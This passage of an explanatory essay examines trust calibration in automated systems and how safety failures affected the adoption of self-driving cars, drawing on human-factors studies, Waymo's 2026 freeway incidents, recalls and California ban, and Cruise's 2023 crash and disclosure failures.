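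Rebecca Wiczorek and Dietrich Manzey compared likelihood alarms with ordinary alarms in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (2014). Participants responded to alarms while doing another task, and some could check the underlying data before responding. With likelihood alarms, participants reported more trust, complied more with alarms and did better at both tasks. They did best when they had likelihood alarms and could also check the data. With ordinary alarms, checking improved their responses but worsened their performance on the other task, presumably because they could not tell which alarms were worth checking.

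#### Displays of the machine's confidence

A machine can also show the probability that its current output is correct. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter tested this in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information* (2006). Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 simulated approaches with an aid that detected ice on the aircraft and recommended a response. All of them knew how reliable the aid was overall, and half also saw its confidence, updated as conditions changed.

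Pilots who saw the updates had fewer ice-related stalls and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. They also estimated the aid's accuracy better. They could not have judged which recommendation to doubt from the aid's overall reliability.

A confidence display helps only if the machine is right more often when its stated confidence is high, and if the operator can do something useful when it is low. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2020), Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy asked people to predict others' incomes with an AI's help. Showing the AI's confidence helped participants adjust their trust from case to case, but it did not make the final decisions more accurate. When the AI's confidence was low, participants mostly had no extra information to draw on. McGuirl and Sarter's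 pilots did, because they could feel how the aircraft responded.

#### Practice with failures

Operators who have only seen a machine succeed may not check it. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. The aid gave some of them wrong diagnoses during training. The researchers then recorded how much of the relevant information each person looked at before accepting its diagnoses.

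People who had experienced failures checked more, though still not everything they needed to. This result is more useful than a change in trust ratings because it concerns behaviour. But checking is only the first part of relying on a system correctly, because someone who checks can still misread the evidence.

The number of failures operators see in training probably affects how willing they are to rely on a system. Dietvorst's participants abandoned a good model after seeing its errors, and ten failures in a row affected what Ayoub and colleagues' students would do long after the car had improved. Trainers therefore need to show failures without making them seem more common than they are, and tell operators the true failure rate. F-16 pilots mostly practised with Auto GCAS working properly, which made them comfortable with its recovery but did not teach them to recognise when the system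 was unavailable.

#### Explanations and apologies

Designers can program a machine to explain its errors, apologise for them or promise to do better, which researchers call trust repair. Paul Robinette, Ayanna Howard and Alan Wagner tested it with 319 people in *Timing Is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (2015). A robot made a mistake while guiding participants through a virtual office. In a later emergency, they could follow the robot or find their own way out.

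Apologies and promises persuaded more people to follow the robot again if it delivered them when it next asked for trust, but not if it delivered them immediately after the mistake. The experiment measured whether people relied on the robot as well as what they thought of it. It did not measure whether they were right to rely on it, since the robot's words contained no evidence that it would navigate better the second time.

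Attempts to repair trust become less effective after repeated mistakes. In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!* (2023), Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert had people work with a robot that kept making errors. None of the repairs they tested (apologies, explanations, promises and denials) fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness, and denials were the least effective. The participants' lower trust was reasonable if the robot's performance had not improved.

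An explanation can be more useful than an apology if it tells the operator when the machine is likely to fail again. F-16 pilots who learned that a hardware fault had caused an error knew what to watch for. But after students in Dzindolet's study learned why their aid might err, they relied on it more, even when they shouldn't have.

### Why more trust is the wrong goal

Suppose a machine makes 100 recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong, and accepting a wrong one does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one. The table compares three operators.

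| Operator | Wrong recommendations accepted | Right recommendations rejected | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 70% of all recommendations | 14 | 24 | 164 |
| Accepts 90% of all recommendations | 18 | 8 | 188 |
| Accepts 90% of right ones and 30% of wrong ones | 6 | 8 | 68 |

An apology that raised an operator's acceptance rate from 70% to 90% would count as successful trust repair but would increase the harm by about 15%. If both mistakes were equally bad, the same change would reduce the total from 38 to 26, so more trust can help even when the machine has not improved. Nobody can tell from the trust rating alone whether more trust helps, and safety systems usually exist because one mistake is much worse than the other. The third operator does best in either case, by telling good recommendations from bad ones.

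People can also trust a machine too much without encouragement. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette and colleagues filled a real building with artificial smoke and set off the alarm. All 26 participants followed a robot to find the way out, although half had seen it navigate badly a few minutes earlier.

A good design can lower operators' trust. In *Presenting System Uncertainty in Automotive UIs for Supporting Trust Calibration in Autonomous Driving*, Tove Helldin and colleagues (2013) put 59 drivers in a simulated self-driving car and showed some of them how uncertain the system was. Those drivers trusted the car less and took control faster when they needed to. They also spent more time looking away from the road. That was safe only if the display warned them of every problem, but a car that has not detected a stopped vehicle may show no uncertainty.

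The moderate trust of F-16 pilots in the first year of the field study therefore called for improving the system rather than publicizing it. The system had made errors, and pilots later complained of a new kind of nuisance. Lyons reports that the researchers shared what they learned with the engineers, who used it to improve the system. By the third year, a fix for the nuisance was on its way.

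## How safety failures slow or reverse adoption

An F-16 pilot who distrusts Auto GCAS can switch it off for one flight. With most machines, customers also decide whether to buy or ride in them, and regulators decide whether to permit them.

Operators, customers and regulators learn about safety failures and respond to them differently. Operators mostly judge from their own experience, such as a run of false alarms, and can change their minds on the next trip. Customers seldom see a failure but hear about it in the news, and they may also leave if the company's response makes the service slower or more expensive. Regulators rely on crash reports, recall filings and sometimes a widely shared video. They can take every autonomous vehicle off a road at once, even if passengers are still willing to ride.

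### Waymo on the freeway

In November 2025, Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. It was the first company in the United States to offer the public fully driverless freeway rides, according to eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides*.

#### The first pause and recall

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone, and five similar events followed on 19 April. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the software failed to recognise the construction zone or put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards.

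One passenger, Elliot Slade, said his Waymo sped up as it passed construction signs and that police chased it. He recalled telling his fiancée they were going to die, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* reports that Waymo offered three free rides.

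Waymo stopped its freeway service in all four regions that had it, which by then included Miami. In June it recalled 3,871 cars. Waymo owns the cars, so the recall consisted of installing new software. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them priority over other hazards and made cars slow down when they might be in one.

Waymo also made more remote assistance available to a car that entered a freeway construction zone. This human fallback may be too slow. At 65 mph, a car covers about 145 metres in five seconds, so it could reach the workers before an answer arrives. Clubic's French report *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute* raises the same problem.

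Every car had the update by 29 June, and passengers returned to the freeways from 29 July, starting in Phoenix. Waymo said it was resuming service everywhere, "including areas with construction", according to Gizmodo. In August, a second state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, approved Waymo's updated passenger safety plan for a larger service area (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). Austin got freeway service in September.

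#### The ban in November

The new software did not solve the problem. Waymo's cars had eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break. Police do this by zigzagging across all the lanes with their lights on to slow the traffic behind them, as Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. The Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past, and an officer swerved in front of it. Video of the encounter spread widely. Waymo tightened its limits on where the cars could drive, but three more closed-lane incidents occurred on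 9 November.

On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo's spokesperson told Kelety that the company stopped freeway rides in its other markets the same day (*Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026). The order became public on 17 November.

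Two days later, Waymo filed two recalls, each of which appears to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo was still working on the fix at the end of November, and the interim remedy is to keep the cars off freeways. The other concerns people directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision that happened after a car obeyed an officer's directions and something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo finished that update on 6 November.

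Nobody outside Waymo can tell whether the June update reduced the rate of incidents, because calculating it requires the number of miles driven on freeways. The DMV had reason to act regardless of the rate because, it said, the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action. When a hazard recurs after a company says it has fixed it, regulators have reason to doubt the company's next assurance.

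The pause on freeway rides also affects passengers whose cars never went near a construction zone. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* notes that losing freeways could change the routes, the length of rides and the cost compared with Uber or Lyft. Because of the failures, Waymo's remaining freeway tests have trained specialists behind the wheel, although the company designed these cars to need no human fallback on board.

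To return to California's freeways, Waymo has to give the DMV evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The DMV has not set a date for a decision.

### Cruise and the information it withheld

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, lost much more after a single crash. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. It then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over to reach a minimal risk condition. The software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and did not detect that she was under the car.

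The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, Cruise first showed officials a video that ended before the dragging. Cruise disputed this. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had meant to show regulators the full video without explaining it. Poor internet connections interrupted the video in some meetings, and nobody told the officials about the dragging.

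Quinn Emanuel criticised the judgement of Cruise's leaders and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials, but it did not find that they had set out to deceive regulators. Later that year, however, Cruise admitted submitting a false report, which left out the dragging, to influence a federal investigation.

Cruise stopped all its driverless operations, its chief executive resigned, and the company cut about a quarter of its staff. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

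Cruise probably made the consequences worse by withholding information. It recalled 950 cars in November 2023 to correct the software with an update. But regulators judge an update partly from what the company reports about it, so a company they no longer trust loses its main way of showing that it has fixed a fault. Waymo lost freeway service but kept operating on city streets, while Cruise lost permission to operate cars without a human driver anywhere in California.

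Cruise's failure had other causes besides withholding information. The DMV had already asked the company to halve its fleet in August 2023, after a collision with a fire engine. General Motors attributed its withdrawal to the time and money needed to expand and to growing competition.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo was banned from California freeways despite a good overall safety record. The company claims 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries than human drivers (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). It also estimates that its cars spared at least 841 people an injury over 270 million miles to the end of June 2026.

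Researchers need a crash rate for human drivers on similar roads to produce figures of this kind. In a study of 56.7 million driverless miles, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo (2025) calculated one from police-reported crashes and estimated mileage in the cities where Waymo operates. They raised it to account for injury crashes that people don't report to the police, and adjusted it for the areas where Waymo's cars drive most. The cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than this benchmark.

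Comparisons of minor crashes are less reliable because Waymo has to report even slight contacts, while human drivers may not report theirs. Crashes that set off an airbag are easier to compare because they usually leave a record, whoever was driving.

#### Independent checks and critics

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo's crash rate in Phoenix was 76% lower than that of human drivers, according to *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix*. The institute used federal crash data, and its researchers acknowledged that differences in reporting rules make it hard to compare the two accurately. The insurer Swiss Re compared liability claims instead, which avoids some of these differences. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers would have had, though Waymo employees helped write the study.

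A growing fleet can have more crashes even as its crash rate per mile falls. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled last year as the company added vehicles, but the newspaper's analysis found that crashes per million miles fell. Residents who hear only about the accidents could easily conclude that the cars are becoming less safe.

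Comparisons with the average human driver still call for caution. That average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars with worn brakes, so a machine can beat it and still be worse than a sober driver in a new car. Deaths are also too rare for a reliable comparison. At the US rate of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, average drivers would have about three fatalities in 270 million miles, but the count could be one or six by chance alone.

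According to Clubic, Phil Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks Waymo's cars have mishandled subtle details, such as a gap between two cones, since Waymo switched to software that learns driving from examples instead of following rules that engineers wrote. Such software can fail when familiar objects are arranged in an unusual way.

Several methods show that Waymo's cars crash much less than human drivers on city streets. But Kusano and colleagues studied surface streets, so the DMV cannot use their result to judge how the cars behave on a freeway with a closed lane.

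### What distrust costs

When people avoid a machine that drives more safely than they do, some of them have crashes they would otherwise have avoided. Suppose that over a certain mileage, human drivers would have 200 serious crashes and the machine would have 160. If distrust leads people to use the machine for only half of those miles, the machine has 80 crashes and human drivers have 100. The total is 180, which is 20 more than if the machine had driven all the miles.

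On roads where the machine is worse than people, the sign reverses and distrust prevents crashes. In general, if people have H crashes and the machine M over the same mileage, and the machine drives a share u of it, the total is

H − u·(H − M).

Reducing u raises the total when M is below H and lowers it when M is above H.

A machine can be safer than human drivers on one kind of road and less safe on another. Suppose 180 of the human drivers' 200 crashes happen on city streets and 20 on freeways, while the machine would have 120 on city streets and 40 on freeways.

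| Who drives | Crashes on streets | Crashes on freeways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People everywhere | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| The machine everywhere | 120 | 40 | 160 |
| Half each, on both kinds of road | 150 | 30 | 180 |
| The machine on streets, people on freeways | 120 | 20 | 140 |

Suppose a machine is 20% safer than human drivers overall but twice as dangerous on freeways. Compared with letting it drive everywhere, general distrust that halves its use across all roads leads to 20 more crashes, while a ban limited to freeways prevents 20. The DMV's order resembles this kind of ban, although nobody has published figures that show whether Waymo's cars crash more than people do on freeways.

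The saving also depends on what replaces the banned trips, so a regulator needs to know where the traffic will go. In the table, people take over the freeway driving. A robotaxi company may instead send its cars on longer routes through city streets, where crashes are more frequent. If half the mileage in the example were on freeways and the machine drove the same distance on streets instead, it would have 240 crashes, more than if it had stayed on the freeway.

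#### Why an average does not settle a specific hazard

Crash statistics can also leave out a hazard entirely. None of the 11 closed-lane incidents in October and November caused a collision, so they added nothing to Waymo's crash rate. But 11 incidents are too few to show that driving into a closed lane is safe. If each had a 24% chance of causing a collision, there would be about a 5% chance that none of the 11 would cause one.

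Hogan doubts that the attempt to pass the police would have ended badly, because Waymo's cars are good at avoiding collisions. That may be right for a patrol car with flashing lights, but a worker repairing a closed lane is on foot and has reason to assume that no traffic will come through.

An average also doesn't distinguish between the people who benefit and the people at risk. If safer city driving spares ten passengers an injury and a car in a construction zone injures one worker, there are nine fewer injuries overall, but the worker didn't benefit from the safer driving and never agreed to the risk. This gives a regulator a reason to restrict one hazard even when the machine's overall safety record is better than people's.

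The argument does not support banning everything the machine does. According to SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up*, the California Teamsters, a union that represents drivers, have demanded that the state revoke Waymo's licence, citing a "growing list of red flags". If the street record is as good as the evidence suggests, removing the cars from city streets would probably cause more injuries than it prevented.

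### Surveys and ridership

In a survey that the American Automobile Association (AAA) published in February 2025, 61% of US drivers said they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car, and 13% said they would trust one. A year earlier, 66% were afraid and 9% trusted the cars.

Meanwhile, Waymo grew from about 250,000 paid rides a week in April 2025 to what it says were over half a million trips a week in November 2026, even without freeway service.

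The two trends are compatible because a taxi company does not need most people's trust. Thirteen percent of the more than 230 million licensed drivers in the United States is about 30 million people, far more than Waymo's present fleet could serve. The number of cars and the places where regulators allow them therefore probably limit ridership more than public fear does, which makes a survey of all drivers a poor predictor of near-term bookings.

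Widespread distrust may slow adoption more through politics than through lost riders. People who never ride in the cars still share the road with them, and they vote, complain to city officials and share videos. Waymo needs regulators' approval to keep expanding. It aimed for as many as one million paid rides a week by the end of 2026, according to Developments Today's *Freeway service paused across four markets*.

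Ridership is also a poor measure of how passengers react to failures. The total can rise even as some passengers leave after a frightening trip, because the service gains new ones when it opens in another city. To measure the effect of the November incidents, a researcher would have to compare how often the same people booked rides before and after, and separate the effect of lost trust from that of slower routes.

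### How safe people want the cars to be

*How safe is safe enough?* (Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan, 2021) reports three studies, with 4,566 participants, on how safe a self-driving car would have to be before people chose it over a human driver. Participants set extremely high standards, possibly higher than manufacturers can meet.

They attribute the demands to two biases. One is algorithm aversion, which makes people less tolerant of a machine's errors than of a person's. The other is the better-than-average effect, in which most people believe they drive more safely than most others. Suppose a driver with an average record thinks he would have 100 serious crashes for every 200 that average drivers have. A machine that would have 160 then looks 60% more dangerous than his own driving, although it would make him safer. Telling him that the machine is safer than the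 average driver does not help, because he believes he is safer than average too.

Some drivers are right to refuse an autonomous car that is only slightly safer than the average driver. Crashes are concentrated among people who speed, drink or have little experience, so a careful driver could be much safer than average, and safer than the car.

Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu (2019), in another paper called *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, also found that people want a large margin. Their respondents in China would tolerate the cars only if they were four to five times as safe as human drivers. Waymo claims an 82% reduction in injury crashes, which would make its cars about 5.6 times as safe as human drivers on city streets. They would meet even this standard there if people believed the figure.

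Delaying autonomous cars until they are much safer than human drivers can also lead to more deaths. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation modelled American road deaths under different rules for introducing the cars. Allowing them once they were 10% safer than the average human driver usually saved more lives in the long run than waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. This result depends on people continuing to accept and improve the cars despite continued crashes. If early failures led to a long ban, waiting could save more lives.

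Shariff and colleagues suggest that advocates may have emphasized safety too much. Waymo's growth is consistent with this, since passengers may choose a robotaxi for its price, privacy or convenience without comparing crash rates. But people's answers to a hypothetical question can also differ from what they do when a real ride is available.

### Whether one company's failure lowers trust in others

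A company with a good record can suffer from a competitor's failure if people think all self-driving cars are alike. *Algorithmic Transference* (Chiara Longoni, Luca Cian and Ellie Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies of government decisions with 3,724 participants. After reading about an algorithm's failure, participants expected other algorithms to fail too. They drew weaker conclusions about people doing the same work after reading about one person's failure. They also saw algorithms as more similar to one another than people are.

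The participants were judging government services, and surveys about cars give less consistent results. The share of American drivers who told AAA they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% to 73% after Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg and a Tesla driver using Autopilot died, both in March 2018. Most of the drivers surveyed had probably never seen an Uber test car, so distrust seems to have spread from one company to the whole technology, though the survey can't separate the effects of the two crashes.

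Fear did not rise similarly after the Cruise crash. It had jumped from 55% to 68% between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, before the crash, and was 66% in the next survey. People may have blamed Cruise in particular, or those most easily frightened may already have been afraid.

When one company's system fails, it is reasonable to distrust a second company if it shares the cause of the failure. Two firms that buy the same faulty sensor, or whose software learns from similar examples, may well fail in the same way. Clubic expects Waymo's rivals to face similar obstacles once they reach the same stage. However, Cruise's handling of its video was not evidence about another company's honesty.

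California's regulators suspended Cruise's permits in 2023 but left Waymo's in place, and in March 2024 they allowed Waymo to extend its paid driverless service to Los Angeles. Companies have sometimes been more cautious than regulators. Toyota's cars did not use Uber's software, but after the Uber crash Toyota paused its own tests on public roads because it was concerned about the emotional effect on its test drivers.
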